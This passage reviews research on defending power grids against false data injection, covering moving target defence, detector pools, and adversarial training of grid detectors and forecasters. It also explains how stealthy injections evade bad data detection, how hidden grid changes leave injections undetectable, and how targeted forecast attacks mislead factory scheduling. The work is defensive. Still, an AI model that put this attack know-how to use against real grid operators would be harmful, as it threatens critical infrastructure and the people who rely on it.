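Changing more lines can make the defence worse. If the operator raises the reactance of both lines at bus 2 by 20%, the bus's column in H shrinks in proportion, so the old injection is still consistent with the new grid, as a slightly larger shift of the same angle. Raising all three reactances by the same percentage leaves the loop condition unchanged.

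In the third move, the attacker can pass only by shifting the two buses in a ratio that depends on the new reactances. Zhang and colleagues concluded from a similar three-bus case that an attacker who doesn't know the new settings could hardly guess the right ratio. That conclusion depends on perfect meters. With meter errors of 0.01, an attacker who shifts either bus alone by 0.01 leaves a residual well under the threshold and usually escapes detection without knowing the ratio.

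### Complete and incomplete MTD

Zhang and colleagues call an MTD complete if, ignoring meter errors, no injection built on H passes the bad data detector after the move. All four moves in the table are incomplete, and no other choice of reactances would be complete on the triangle. If the three readings are treated as the coordinates of a point in space, the readings that fit H form a plane through the origin, and those that fit H' form another. Two planes through the origin always share at least a line, and an injection on that line fits both matrices.

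On a grid with n unknown angles, the readings that fit H form an n-dimensional space, and so do those that fit H'. Their overlap has dimension

2n − rank([H H'])

where [H H'] is the two matrices side by side and the rank counts its independent columns. MTD is complete when the rank reaches 2n, which leaves no overlap. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids*, collected the published conditions for this. The table applies them to the triangle and to the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid, with a meter on every bus and at both ends of every line.

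| Condition | Triangle, 2 angles | IEEE 14-bus system, 13 angles |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2n lines | 3, needs 4 | 20, needs 26 |
| At least 2n meters | 3, needs 4 | 54, needs 26 |
| Every bus on two or more lines | Met | Bus 8 has only one |
| At least n changed lines, which together reach every bus | First move changes 1, needs 2 | Lakshminarayana and Yau changed 6, needs 13 |

The condition on lines is the hardest to meet. A meter on a bus measures the sum of the flows on its lines, so the line flows determine every reading. A grid with L lines has an L-dimensional space of possible flows, which can contain two n-dimensional spaces that overlap only at zero if L is at least 2n. Otherwise the overlap has at least 2n − L dimensions, which is one for the triangle and six for the 14-bus system. The same argument, applied to readings instead of flows, gives the condition on meters.

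A bus on a single line is not part of any loop, so no loop condition constrains its angle. Changing the line's reactance only rescales the bus's column in H, so an attacker can always shift the bus's estimated angle. The last condition holds because the rank starts at n and each changed line raises it by at most one. A bus keeps its old column if none of its lines change, as bus 3 did.

Zhang and colleagues gave an example of complete MTD on a four-bus grid with a line between every pair of buses, so there are six lines and three unknown angles. The operator changes lines 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4. An old injection survives only if some set of angle shifts on the old grid and some set on the new grid produce the same false flows. On the three unchanged lines, equal flows mean equal angle differences, and because those lines connect all four buses, the two sets of shifts must be identical. On the three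 changed lines, the same angle difference gives a different flow unless it is zero. Those lines also connect all four buses, so every shift must be zero and no old injection survives. The paper's abstract gives the requirement as more than n changed lines, but this example needs exactly n, which is three here.

Few grids have that many lines. Zhang and colleagues checked the 41 test grids supplied with MATPOWER, a widely used simulation package, and found only three with more than 2n lines. A grid of 1,000 buses would need 1,998. A single town or power station connected by only one line also rules out complete MTD, however many lines the rest of the grid has. Meeting every condition in the table is still not sufficient, because an operator who changes all the lines in the same proportion exposes nothing. In practice, therefore, the design problem is to make an incomplete MTD as good as possible.

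### Rank and principal angles

The rank determines how many independent directions an attacker has left, but it does not measure how visible an injection in the other directions would be. Raising x12 from 0.1 to 0.1001 increases the rank as much as raising it to 0.12. With the smaller change, however, the false shift at bus 2 leaves a residual nearly 200 times smaller, too small for any real meter to reveal.

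Principal angles measure how far apart the two spaces lie. The smallest, θ₁, is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each space:

cos θ₁ = max uᵀv, where u fits H, v fits H' and both have length 1

Each later angle comes from the same search, limited to directions perpendicular to those already found, until there are n angles. Each dimension of overlap gives one zero angle. After the first move in the triangle, the two angles are 0 and about 5 degrees. Raising x12 to 0.12 and lowering x13 to 0.08 increases the second angle to about 9 degrees.

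An injection of length |a| along the direction of angle θ leaves a residual of |a| sin θ before noise, and every other injection falls between the extremes that the smallest and largest angles set. Xu showed how meter errors enter. After scaling every reading by its meter's error, the squared residual under attack follows a non-central chi-squared distribution, whose non-centrality parameter for such an injection is

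λ = |a|² sin² θ

An alarm becomes more likely as λ increases. The smallest angle therefore determines the defender's worst case, and in a noisy grid it is a much better guide than rank.

In the triangle, an attack must leave a residual of about 4.2 standard deviations to have a 95% chance of raising an alarm at a 1% false-alarm rate. With meter errors of 0.01, that is a residual of 0.042. After the first move, even an injection in the most exposed direction must be 0.48 long to leave that much, while the false shift at bus 2 was 0.14 long. No move can reach 95% against an injection shorter than 0.042, because the residual never exceeds the length of the injection. Xu proved the general form of this limit. A defender therefore has to decide which attacks are too small to worry about before choosing a move.

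### Which angle the papers compute

Lakshminarayana and Yau introduced the smallest principal angle as a design measure. They chose the cheapest move for which this angle exceeds a set value, and tested values up to 0.45 radians (26 degrees) on the 14-bus system with D-FACTS devices on six lines. By their definition, the smallest angle in this setup is always zero. Changing six lines can raise the rank from 13 to at most 19, so at least seven of the thirteen angles are zero whatever the settings.

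The likely explanation is in their appendix, which bounds the residual by |a| sin γ, where γ is the angle they call the smallest. That bound holds for the largest angle. With the smallest angle, it would imply that no injection on this system ever leaves a residual, which their own simulations contradict. If the program computed the largest angle, their results describe the most exposed injections, and the angle can be large even when seven dimensions of injections never trigger an alarm. Randomly chosen injections almost always have some component in an exposed direction, which would explain why the share detected rose with the angle in their simulations. Those simulations give no assurance against an attacker who finds one of the undetectable directions.

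In the same paper's theoretical ideal, the two spaces are at right angles, so every injection leaves its full length as residual. This condition is much stronger than full rank, although Lakshminarayana and colleagues call the two equivalent. Two lines that cross at 5 degrees satisfy the rank condition because they share only one point, but they are far from perpendicular. On the triangle, the widest angle that D-FACTS devices can produce is about 30 degrees, even if reactances can change by 50% in either direction.

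Xu treated the zero angles separately. The earlier article version of that work, *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021), explains that on a grid where complete MTD is impossible, the worst-case detection rate always equals the false-alarm rate. Maximising the smallest angle is then pointless, so the method follows three other rules:

- Place the devices so that as few angles as possible are zero. On the 14-bus system the minimum is six, and Xu reached it with seven devices.
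- Rule out moves that leave an injection at any single bus undetectable, except at buses like bus 8 that no move can protect.
- Among the moves that remain, make the smallest non-zero angle as large as possible.

On the triangle, the rule about single buses allows only one move from the first table, the one that raises x12 and lowers x13. An undetectable injection is still possible, but the attacker must coordinate shifts at two buses, in a ratio that depends on settings the attacker has not yet learned.

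### Detection, operating cost and hiddenness

Operators choose generator outputs, and the settings of any D-FACTS devices, to meet demand at the lowest cost. Deliberately moving away from those settings can leave that cost unchanged or raise it. Lakshminarayana and Yau define the operating cost of MTD as the relative rise in the optimal power flow cost:

(C' − C) / C

where C is the lowest generation cost without the move and C' the lowest with it.

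Physical MTD is most expensive when lines are already close to their limits. In the triangle, customers draw 0.2 at bus 2 and 1.1 at bus 3, all supplied by the generator at bus 1. After x12 rises to 0.12, the flows f12, f13 and f23 are 0.469, 0.831 and 0.269. If line 1–3 can carry 0.9, generation doesn't change and the move costs nothing. If it can carry only 0.82, a generator at bus 3 has to produce 1.6 of the 130 megawatts. With fuel at $20 per megawatt-hour at bus 1 and $50 at bus 3, the cost of generation rises from $2,600 to about $2,649 an hour, or 1.9%.

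A more expensive move is not necessarily a better one. On a four-bus grid, Lakshminarayana and Yau changed one line at a time by 20% and tried two injections built on the old matrix. Each of the four moves exposed one injection but left no residual for the other. Going by the generator outputs they list, the moves raised the generation cost by between 0.1% and 1.1%. They compare MTD to insurance, for which the operator pays a premium whether or not an attack comes.

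The third consideration is hiddenness, meaning that an attacker watching the meters cannot tell that the grid has changed. An attacker who learns of a move can stop, gather new readings and try again. The first move in the triangle is easy to spot. The attacker can put the genuine readings taken after the move into the old loop condition and get a residual of 0.054. That is about five times the residual that the attack left for the operator to find, because the genuine flows are several times larger than the falsification.

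The operator can hide the move by also raising x13 to 0.1125. The flows then stay at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, so the attacker sees no change. With both changes, the false shift at bus 2 is about as detectable as before, with a residual of 0.010. But the genuine readings fit both the old and new matrices, so any multiple of them does too. An attacker can inflate every reading by 10%, adding (0.05, 0.08, 0.03), and go undetected without knowing H'. A perfectly hidden move therefore always leaves an undetectable injection that the attacker can construct from the meter readings alone.

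In the linear model, a move that leaves every flow unchanged also leaves generation and its cost unchanged. Choosing moves that are hidden from the attacker and choosing moves that cost little therefore lead to the same moves here, and these are worse at detecting attacks. Lakshminarayana and colleagues note that moves also become less hidden as demand changes. If demand at bus 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the attacker's check of the old loop condition leaves a residual of about 0.010, which is too small to see in one set of readings but clear in the average of a few dozen.

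Designers combine these aims in different ways. Lakshminarayana and Yau minimise cost subject to a required angle, while other designs maximise detection subject to a limit on how much the measurements may change. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) subtracts a weighted cost from a measure of detectability. The measure uses the full nonlinear equations, under which the readings that fit a grid no longer form a flat space. It is the squared distance from an attack built on the old grid to the closest readings that the new grid could produce, averaged over a range of assumed attacks and operating conditions. Because it is an average, a move that exposes most attacks can score well even if a few remain invisible.

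### How often to move

The operator has to move again before the attacker learns H' from new readings. Lakshminarayana and Yau estimated how long this learning takes from earlier research, in which an attacker needed 500 to 1,000 sets of readings from the 14-bus system to build injections that go undetected. They assumed readings 5 to 10 seconds apart and concluded that learning takes a few hours, so hourly moves might be realistic.

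Their figures give a range of 42 minutes to 2 hours and 47 minutes, so an hourly schedule would be slightly too slow against the fastest attacker. They considered the assumption generous to the attacker, who learns from variation in demand, because readings taken seconds apart are nearly the same. The estimate comes from a 14-bus grid and one learning method, and it assumes an attacker who starts from nothing after each move. An attacker who knows the layout and the old reactances has fewer values to estimate, and later experiments with attackers who relearn the grid are directly relevant to this case.

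Periodic moves incur the operating cost all day, whether or not there is an attack. Event-triggered moves happen only after a learned detector raises an alarm. In Xu's version, a neural network trained on normal readings raises the alarm and estimates the possible attack, and an optimisation then chooses the move that best tests for it. If the alarm was false, the readings after the move fit H' and the bad data detector does not trigger. If an attacker is still injecting readings built on H, those readings leave a residual. The estimate matters because a move exposes only some attacks. On the triangle, if the alarm points to bus 3, the defender would change line 1–3 or 2–3, because changing line 1–2 would not expose an attack there.

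Event-triggered moves are cheaper and filter out false alarms, but they depend on the learned detector. If adversarial false data fools the detector, it raises no alarm and the grid does not move. Periodic moves do not need an alarm, so an operator worried about adversarial examples has reason to keep some of them.

### Choosing moves against an opponent

An optimisation that always selects the best move gives the same result under the same conditions. Demand follows daily and weekly patterns, so an attacker could eventually learn which settings the operator uses under which conditions. Game theory addresses this by treating the attacker as an opponent who anticipates the operator's choice.

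Suppose the operator of the triangle will change only one line at a time, either 1–2, which exposes a false shift at bus 2, or 1–3, which exposes one at bus 3. Setting noise aside, an attacker who can predict the choice always succeeds. If the operator picks at random with equal odds, the attacker fails half the time. Suppose also that an undetected attack on bus 3 does three times as much damage as one on bus 2. The operator should then change line 1–3 three times out of four. The attacker can expect to do the same damage at either bus, 0.75 times that of an undetected attack on bus 2, whereas with equal odds the expected damage from attacking bus 3 would be 1.5 times that amount. An operator can thus use game theory to calculate how often to make each change, giving the most protection where an attack would do the most harm. The result is only as accurate as the damage estimates, which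 are hard to make for a large grid.

Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe this approach for defending against coordinated attacks, in which an intruder disconnects a line and falsifies readings to hide the outage. The operator uses the game to select which D-FACTS devices to change, given current conditions and the lines most likely to be attacked. This lowers the cost because the operator need not protect every line equally. Xu's formulation is also a game, but the attacker knows the move before choosing an injection. Under this cautious assumption, the attacker always wins on most grids, so Xu had to set the zero angles aside.

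Xiao and Weng aim for variety without calculating probabilities. They solve the optimisation repeatedly from random starting points and train a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, on the resulting plans. The model generates each new plan by selecting the lines, then setting the size of each change, then adjusting all the changes together. Training gives more weight to plans with good detection and low cost. The operator can then choose from a list of plans, discarding any that need a D-FACTS device already in use for ordinary power flow control.

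### A pool of models

To build a pool of detectors, Chen and colleagues adapted a four-step method from image classification:

1. Train a base detector on normal readings and stealthy injections, then make several copies and add random noise to the weights of each.
2. Retrain each copy to restore its accuracy, using a data set with stealthy injections of different sizes from those given to the others.
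3. Adversarially train some of the copies, and let all of them vote on each set of readings, with the majority deciding.
4. Replace the whole pool at regular intervals.

Even with random weights and different injections, the copies have similar decision boundaries in places because they all learn from normal readings drawn from the same distribution. Some attacks, including one-step ones, therefore fool many copies at once. The adversarial training in step 3 addresses this weakness. Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe other ways to make image models differ, such as using different network architectures or transforming the training data. One scheme uses the most confident model's answer instead of a majority vote.

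Voting helps only as far as the models make different mistakes. Take ten models, each of which an adversarial example fools 30% of the time, and suppose the attack succeeds if six or more are fooled together. The results depend on how the models' errors are related:

| How the errors are related | Attacks that fool six or more |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4.7% |
| One attack in ten fools every model, the rest independent | 11% |
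| All models fooled by the same attacks | 30% |

In the middle case, adding more models would never push the success rate below 10%, because the same tenth of the attacks fools every model. If a five-five tie lets the attack through, the success rate with independent errors rises from 4.7% to 15%, so an odd number of models is safer. Voting can also be worse than relying on one model. If each model is fooled 70% of the time and their errors are independent, 85% of attacks get through.

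The operator could instead raise an alarm whenever any one of the ten models does. An attack would then have to fool all ten, which would happen about six times in a million if their errors were independent. But if each model raised false alarms on 5% of normal readings, the pool would raise them on 40%. A majority vote produces fewer false alarms than a single model, again provided that the errors are independent.

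These calculations assume that the attacker crafts the example against one model and relies on it transferring to the others. An attacker with copies of the whole pool can search for a change that fools most of the models at once, deliberately correlating their errors. Renewal is meant to make those copies useless, but it works only if the new models differ enough from the old ones. Models built from the same base detector and trained on the same kind of data may share many of that detector's weaknesses.

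Changing the grid makes a larger difference. After a move from H to H', adversarial false data built on H leaves a residual, and the operator must retrain the detector on readings from the new configuration. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two defences and replace the pool of detectors whenever the reactances change. They propose to speed up retraining with meta-learning, which starts each new detector from weights that adapt to a new configuration with few examples and training steps. The operator plans periodic moves in advance, so it can train the next pool before the reactances change. An event-triggered move leaves no time for this unless the operator limits it to settings that already have a trained pool.

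## Simulations of adversarial training in detectors, classifiers and forecasters

Researchers have simulated adversarial training on most kinds of machine learning component used in power grids. A useful experiment reports the model's scores on clean and attacked inputs, both before and after adversarial training. It also matters whether the model was trained on the attack used to test it, because an intruder could use a different one.

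### False data and network intrusions

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* gives all four scores for a detector of stealthy injections. The researchers simulated the IEEE 14-bus system with the DC model and generated 1,200 normal sets of readings and 1,200 with an injection of the form Hc. They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among 300 decision trees, on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. They measured recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches, and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all classes. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its recall and its precision, the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct.

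The attacker in this experiment used an evolution strategy with eight rounds. In each round, it generated a set of candidate angle shifts c and kept the one that the forest rated least likely to be an attack, then generated new candidates around it in smaller steps. Every candidate injection had the form Hc, so none triggered the bad data detector. The forest's macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33, the score a detector would get by labelling every set of readings normal when half of them are attacks.

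The researchers then left some lines without meters and required the attacker to keep a fixed error in one target angle, so that a successful evasion would still do harm. The forest scored 0.89 on clean data but caught only 26% of the attacks. After they retrained it on data that included physically consistent injections, some found by the same evolution strategy as the attacks, recall rose to only 53% and the clean score fell to 0.84. Adversarial training that ignored the physics did not bring a comparable improvement, which supports restricting the set S to changes of the form Hc.

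The same researchers trained another forest on a public data set of recorded network traffic and electrical measurements. It has 1,529 half-second windows, each either normal or from one of five kinds of attack, such as ransomware or false data injection. The attacker could move each feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. The undefended forest scored 0.96 on clean data, and the last column of the table shows recovery relative to that score.

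| Attack | Macro-F1, undefended | Macro-F1, adversarially trained | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.79 | 0.93 | 82% |
| Transferred from a substitute network | 0.80 | 0.90 | 63% |
| Adaptive, querying the forest itself | 0.67 | 0.82 | 52% |
| Adaptive, also changing network features | 0.34 | 0.55 | 34% |

The training recovered less of the lost score as the attacks got stronger. The transferred attack was no stronger than random search, because a forest has no gradients to follow and the substitute network's gradients were a poor guide. Good results against transferred attacks are therefore weak evidence that a forest is robust. The data set has no grid layout, so the attacks' changes to the data did not have to obey the physics of the grid. The researchers therefore treat the scores as bounds on the damage, not as the results of attacks that an intruder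 could carry out.

Randomised smoothing gave a macro-F1 of 0.80 under the adaptive attack, close to the 0.82 from adversarial training, but it raised the false alarm rate on normal windows to 9.1%. At two windows a second, that is about eleven false alarms a minute.

### Near-copies in the test data

The clean score of 0.96 depends on how the researchers split the data. Neighbouring windows are almost identical, so a random shuffle puts near-copies of training examples into the test set. The researchers also evaluated the same forest under stricter splits.

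| Division of the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 0.96 |
| Contiguous blocks of time | 0.93 |
| Train on the past, test on the next stretch, from eight starting points | 0.88 on average |
| Train on the first three quarters of each recording, test on the last | 0.80 |

Shuffling inflated the scores of all five types of model tested, by 0.05 to 0.12. Under the chronological test, the scores of the four nonlinear types were within 0.03 of one another. A neural network that reads five consecutive windows had the highest shuffled score, 0.99, and the largest drop, to 0.87. The clean score reported with the attack results is the shuffled one, so the scores under attack are probably inflated too. Even under chronological testing, a model can learn to recognise the recording session instead of the attack, because each kind of attack was recorded in a separate session.

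The effect is much larger on a public data set from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 128 features come from phasor measurement units, relays and logs. The data come in 15 files of near-duplicate rows. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, a tuned tree ensemble scored 0.905 when the researchers split the rows at random and 0.594 when they tested it on files it had not seen. Guessing scores about 0.50. The researchers also examined five earlier studies of the same data, with scores between 0.89 and 0.94. All five used rows from every file for both training and testing.

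The researchers ran their main attack experiments on the random division because a detector that barely beats guessing has little accuracy for an attack to reduce or a defence to restore. They repeated the most important experiments on unseen files. The choice of attack could still decide the result. One of their models compares readings using a simulated quantum circuit. It looked robust to an attack transferred from another network, which lowered its macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.52, but an attack using the model's own gradients lowered it to 0.01. Someone who defended this model and tested it only with transferred attacks would report success whether or not the defence worked.

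One recommendation is to compare every attack with random noise of the same size. For some rows, a black-box attack needed a change of more than half a standard deviation to alter the model's answer, while a smaller amount of random noise also altered it. On two simulated transmission grids, the bad data detector flagged every row that the attacker had changed without regard to the grid's physics. Adversarial training against such rows only teaches a model to resist inputs that an existing check already catches.

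### Surges in household demand

The largest gain in these studies came from a detector of unusual electricity use. In *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, Madabhushi and Dewri (2025) considered an intruder who takes over water heaters, air conditioners and car chargers and switches them on together, producing genuine readings of malicious demand. In a simulation of a nine-bus grid, brief surges of 30 megawatts left the frequency within its safe range, while a sustained surge pushed it below 58.2 hertz and caused a generator to fail.

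The detector works in a single home. A neural network predicts the next minute's consumption from the last 60 minutes, and the detector raises an alarm if the prediction error is large compared with the average error so far. It can miss a surge because the network's predictions rise with it. When the researchers injected 50 kilowatts, the simplest network predicted up to 50 kilowatts, which left almost no error to detect.

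Their training method differs from the min-max problem in several ways. In 5% of the training examples, they changed only the latest of the 60 readings, by 4 to 13 kilowatts, and still trained the network to predict the true next value. They also reversed the attack's sign, so its step should lower the loss instead of raising it. With one reading to change, FGSM can only raise or lower it, and a change of 4 kilowatts in either direction is very large for a home that typically draws about one. The procedure therefore trains the network to ignore sudden jumps but does not prepare it for the worst-case change within a limit.

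Madabhushi and Dewri tested the models on attacks not used in training. Shift attacks add a constant amount, and ramp attacks build up to that amount gradually. They combined 100 attack sizes, from 1 to 100 kilowatts, with 20 frequencies, from 5% to 100% of readings. The table gives results for the first of three homes. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier readings, and the CNN-LSTM adds layers that look for patterns in short stretches of data. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in smaller steps.

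| Network | Training | Recall, shift | False alarms, shift | Recall, ramp | False alarms, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Ordinary | 55.3% | 48.4% | 51.5% | 49.2% |
| Simple network | FGSM | 98.6% | 5.0% | 79.6% | 5.5% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 51.4% | 44.1% | 52.4% | 45.5% |
| LSTM | FGSM | 95.1% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| LSTM | BIM | 45.2% | 18.7% | 44.0% | 20.4% |
| LSTM | PGD | 55.7% | 38.7% | 52.4% | 33.0% |
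| CNN-LSTM | Ordinary | 96.4% | 5.9% | 79.8% | 7.9% |
| CNN-LSTM | FGSM | 96.1% | 5.3% | 81.3% | 7.5% |

Adversarial training greatly improved the simple network but barely helped the CNN-LSTM, which had not followed the surges far even without it. For the LSTM, training on more elaborate attacks gave worse results than training on one-step FGSM, and after training on BIM it caught fewer attacks than with no adversarial training. The pattern was similar for the other two homes, in Mexico and Norway.

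Random changes of 4 to 13 kilowatts, which need no gradients, helped the simple network about as much as the three attack methods did. Random noise had barely helped in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on digits. The difference is probably that the digit classifier failed on precisely aimed changes, whereas the consumption model had not been trained on readings of 10 kilowatts, so any examples of them were enough to correct it. Random changes worked less well for the LSTM, which then missed injections of 100 kilowatts when they affected about 80% of the readings.

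The tests are also fairly easy. A fixed alarm at 12 kilowatts would catch every shift attack of that size or more, which is 89 of the 100 sizes, but Madabhushi and Dewri compared their models with undefended networks and not with such a rule. The networks had trained on readings a minute apart, yet the best one caught over 99% of shift attacks on the Norwegian home, whose readings are an hour apart. This suggests that the networks detected these attacks mainly by the size of the surge. Attacks below 20 kilowatts that affect over 70% of the readings are a harder test, and on these the simple network's recall rose from 28% to 89%. The paper gives the false alarm rate for this case as 3% in its table and 30% in its text.

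The reported false alarm rates may also be too low. Madabhushi and Dewri set the simple network's threshold at the 80th percentile of its scores on validation data, so about a fifth of the normal minutes in that data score above it. The score divides each error by the average error so far, and a large attack raises that average, which lowers the scores of later normal minutes. In a home that nobody attacks, the rate could be closer to 20%, or 288 alarms a day.

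### Power quality and stability classifiers

There is less evidence on classifiers. Tian and colleagues, whose attack on power quality classifiers is described in an earlier section, also used adversarial training as a defence. They generated the training examples with DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between two classes. Madabhushi and Dewri compared their work with four earlier studies, three of which used adversarial training against a single attack method, either FGSM or DeepFool. A model can score well in such a study by learning patterns specific to that one method.

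Madabhushi and Dewri describe a 2023 case study in which an attacker flipped labels in the training data of a classifier that judges whether a grid is stable, marking stable states as unstable and the reverse. The classifier's accuracy fell considerably. Adversarial training offers no obvious help here, because its min-max problem lets the attacker change the input x but takes the label y as correct. A model trained this way on flipped labels learns to give wrong answers even when its inputs are perturbed.

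### Forecasts of demand, wind and prices

The clearest evidence that adversarial training only slightly reduces accuracy on clean data comes from demand forecasting. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) studies an availability attack, which withholds data from a model instead of falsifying it. The forecaster is a piecewise linear network, so a mixed-integer search can find the most damaging attack within a set budget. Adversarial training cut the error on attacked data by more than half and raised the mean absolute percentage error on clean data by 1%. If that figure is in percentage points, it isn't negligible, because one point on a grid with 50,000 megawatts of demand is 500 megawatts, roughly the output of a large gas-fired power station.

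*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) tests an LSTM that predicts a single wind farm's output from a series of wind speed forecasts, and a convolutional network that predicts Germany's total wind power output from weather maps. It considers untargeted attacks, which make the forecast as wrong as possible; semi-targeted attacks, which push it into a chosen range; and targeted attacks, which make it follow a chosen curve. The researchers worry most about targeted attacks, because a wildly wrong forecast is easy to spot, while a plausible false one could affect a market.

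The robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the damage to the forecast with how close the attacker came to the goal. The LSTM scored above 0.78 against every attack, and adversarial training changed its scores little. The convolutional network scored below 0.10 after ordinary training and above 0.46 after adversarial training. The number of inputs probably explains part of the gap between the two models, since a weather map gives an attacker far more values to change. All the attacks used PGD or random noise, so the scores do not cover other search methods.

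*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) summarises Heinrich and colleagues' result as a gain in robustness with a loss of accuracy, and reports the same pattern from an earlier study of solar forecasts. It also describes work that found wind forecasters especially vulnerable at high wind speeds. A single training limit for all weather could therefore be too weak on windy days and needlessly strict on calm ones.

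Kortmann and Cramer studied factories that schedule production for the hours when electricity is cheapest. They trained a convolutional network on German electricity prices from 2023 and 2024 and attacked its inputs, which include forecasts of demand, wind and sun. Their targeted attack is designed to make the network forecast a price curve mirrored around the day's average and stretched by a factor of three. If the original forecast prices for three hours are 20, 50 and 80, the attacker aims for 140, 50 and −40. A factory that needs one hour of power would then buy in the third hour, and if the original forecast was right, it would pay 80 instead of 20.

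When the changes were small enough for a person to overlook, factories kept about 90% of the savings from flexible scheduling. The direction of the forecast error mattered more than its size. In the three-hour example, raising every price by 98 produces the same squared error as the mirrored curve but does not change which hour the factory chooses. Adversarial training that minimises squared error gives the two attacks equal weight.

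### Training on the cost of the decision

End-to-end training replaces the forecast error with the cost of the decision that follows from it. Adding an attacker gives end-to-end adversarial training:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of C(z*(f(x + δ)), y) ]

Here f is the forecaster with weights θ, z* is the schedule that the operator's optimisation chooses for a given forecast, and C is the cost of running that schedule when the actual demand is y. Each training step first finds the input change that makes the cost highest, then adjusts the forecaster to reduce that cost. This requires knowing how the schedule responds to the forecast, so the designers differentiate through the optimisation. If a generator is already at its limit, a small change in the forecast may not change the schedule. The gradient is then zero, so a gradient-based search has no direction to follow.

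Suppose demand will be 100 megawatts, and the forecaster is accurate until an attacker shifts its output by up to 10 megawatts either way. Each megawatt of shortage costs the operator $50 an hour and each megawatt of surplus costs $5. Squared error is the same for both shifts, but a forecast of 90 costs $500 an hour and one of 110 costs $50. End-to-end adversarial training can respond by making the forecaster aim high. The best choice is to add about 8.2 megawatts, which makes the two worst cases equally expensive:

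50 × (10 − 8.2) ≈ 5 × (10 + 8.2) ≈ $91 an hour

The worst-case cost falls from $500 to $91, but the operator pays about $41 an hour for surplus power when there is no attack. The forecaster is now less accurate by the usual measure, but in this example it saves the operator money on average if attacks occur in more than about one hour in eleven. The frequency of attacks therefore matters as much as their size.

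Xu's adversarially trained demand forecaster, described earlier, is an example. *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (2025), an overview of learning in grid operation, cites a related framework called E2E-AT. Other researchers have mostly measured how end-to-end training improves cost without an attacker. *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (2017) trained a forecaster on generator scheduling costs, using over eight years of real grid data. The forecaster performed 38.6% better on those costs than one trained on squared error, but only 8.6% better than one trained on squared error with more weight on expensive mistakes.

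Results are similar for microgrids, which are small networks with their own generation and storage. *An End-to-End Approach for Microgrid Probabilistic Forecasting and Robust Operation* (2025) describes a forecaster trained together with a robust scheduling method. This lowered the net daily cost from $5,127 to $4,205 on a 33-bus system and saved about 12.6% on a 69-bus system. The schedule protects against ordinary errors in forecasts of demand and renewable output, but it may still fail if an attacker chooses the most expensive combination of errors.

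### Repairing inputs instead of retraining

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, consider forecasters built on large pretrained models whose weights the operator cannot change. They argue that adversarial training takes a lot of computation for models of this size and tends to overfit to the attacks used in training. They instead screen the forecaster's inputs. Six small models each examine a different kind of evidence, such as the input's timing or the forecaster's consistency, and a seventh combines their outputs. The researchers train all seven together by reinforcement learning on labelled clean and attacked examples.

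If the system rejects an input, a repair step finds a similar stretch of the same customer's clean history and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the suspicious signal. Shi and colleagues tested two attack methods on three data sets. Their best configuration had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00, while others scored as low as 0.78 on some of the data. Detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst, within the 16 milliseconds that an industry standard allows for some control messages.

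The repair results are less convincing than the headline reduction of up to 83% in input error suggests. The error is the squared distance from the clean signal divided by that signal's variation, so a value of 1 is as bad as replacing the signal with its average. In one case, repair reduced the error from 519,363 to 203,884, a 61% improvement that leaves the input useless. An attack of that size is also hard to call subtle. In a better case, the error fell from 11.5 to 1.9, which is still above 1.

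Repair also works less well after a seasonal shift or during rare events. With matching history, it removed 61.8% of the input error and made the forecast worse in 2.1% of cases. Under a seasonal shift, it removed 42.8% of the error and made the forecast worse in 8.4% of cases. For rare events, the figures were 29.4% and 9.7%. Screening inputs avoids retraining the forecaster but still needs history that matches present conditions.

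### Accuracy lost and protection against unseen attacks

The studies measure different things, so the table compares the direction and rough size of their results and does not rank them.

| Study and model | Clean result | Attacked result | Attack in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, 14-bus detector | Macro-F1 0.89 to 0.84 | Recall 26% to 53% | Evolution strategy, also used in training |
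| Madabhushi and Dewri, simple network | False alarms 48.4% to 5.0%, measured among attacks | Recall 55.3% to 98.6% | Constant surges, not used in training |
| Madabhushi and Dewri, simple network | False alarms 49.2% to 5.5%, measured among attacks | Recall 51.5% to 79.6% | Gradual surges, not used in training |
| Heinrich and colleagues, convolutional network | Some loss of accuracy | Robustness score below 0.10 to above 0.46 | PGD with three kinds of goal, and random noise |
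| *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* | Percentage error up by 1% | Error cut by more than half | Exact search within a budget |

The measured losses on clean data are modest. The 14-bus detector lost 0.05, about the same as the smallest gap between shuffled and chronological testing in the recorded data. Careless data splitting could therefore mask a loss of this size or make one appear where none exists.

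How well adversarial training protects against a new attack depends on whether that attack resembles the training attacks in the feature the model learned. Madabhushi and Dewri's training kept the simple network's predictions below 5 kilowatts, so it worked against surges many times larger than any in the training data. It worked less well against gradual ramps, whose individual steps can be as small as ordinary changes in consumption. When attacks affected 80% to 100% of readings, recall on ramps was up to 0.33 lower than on constant surges.

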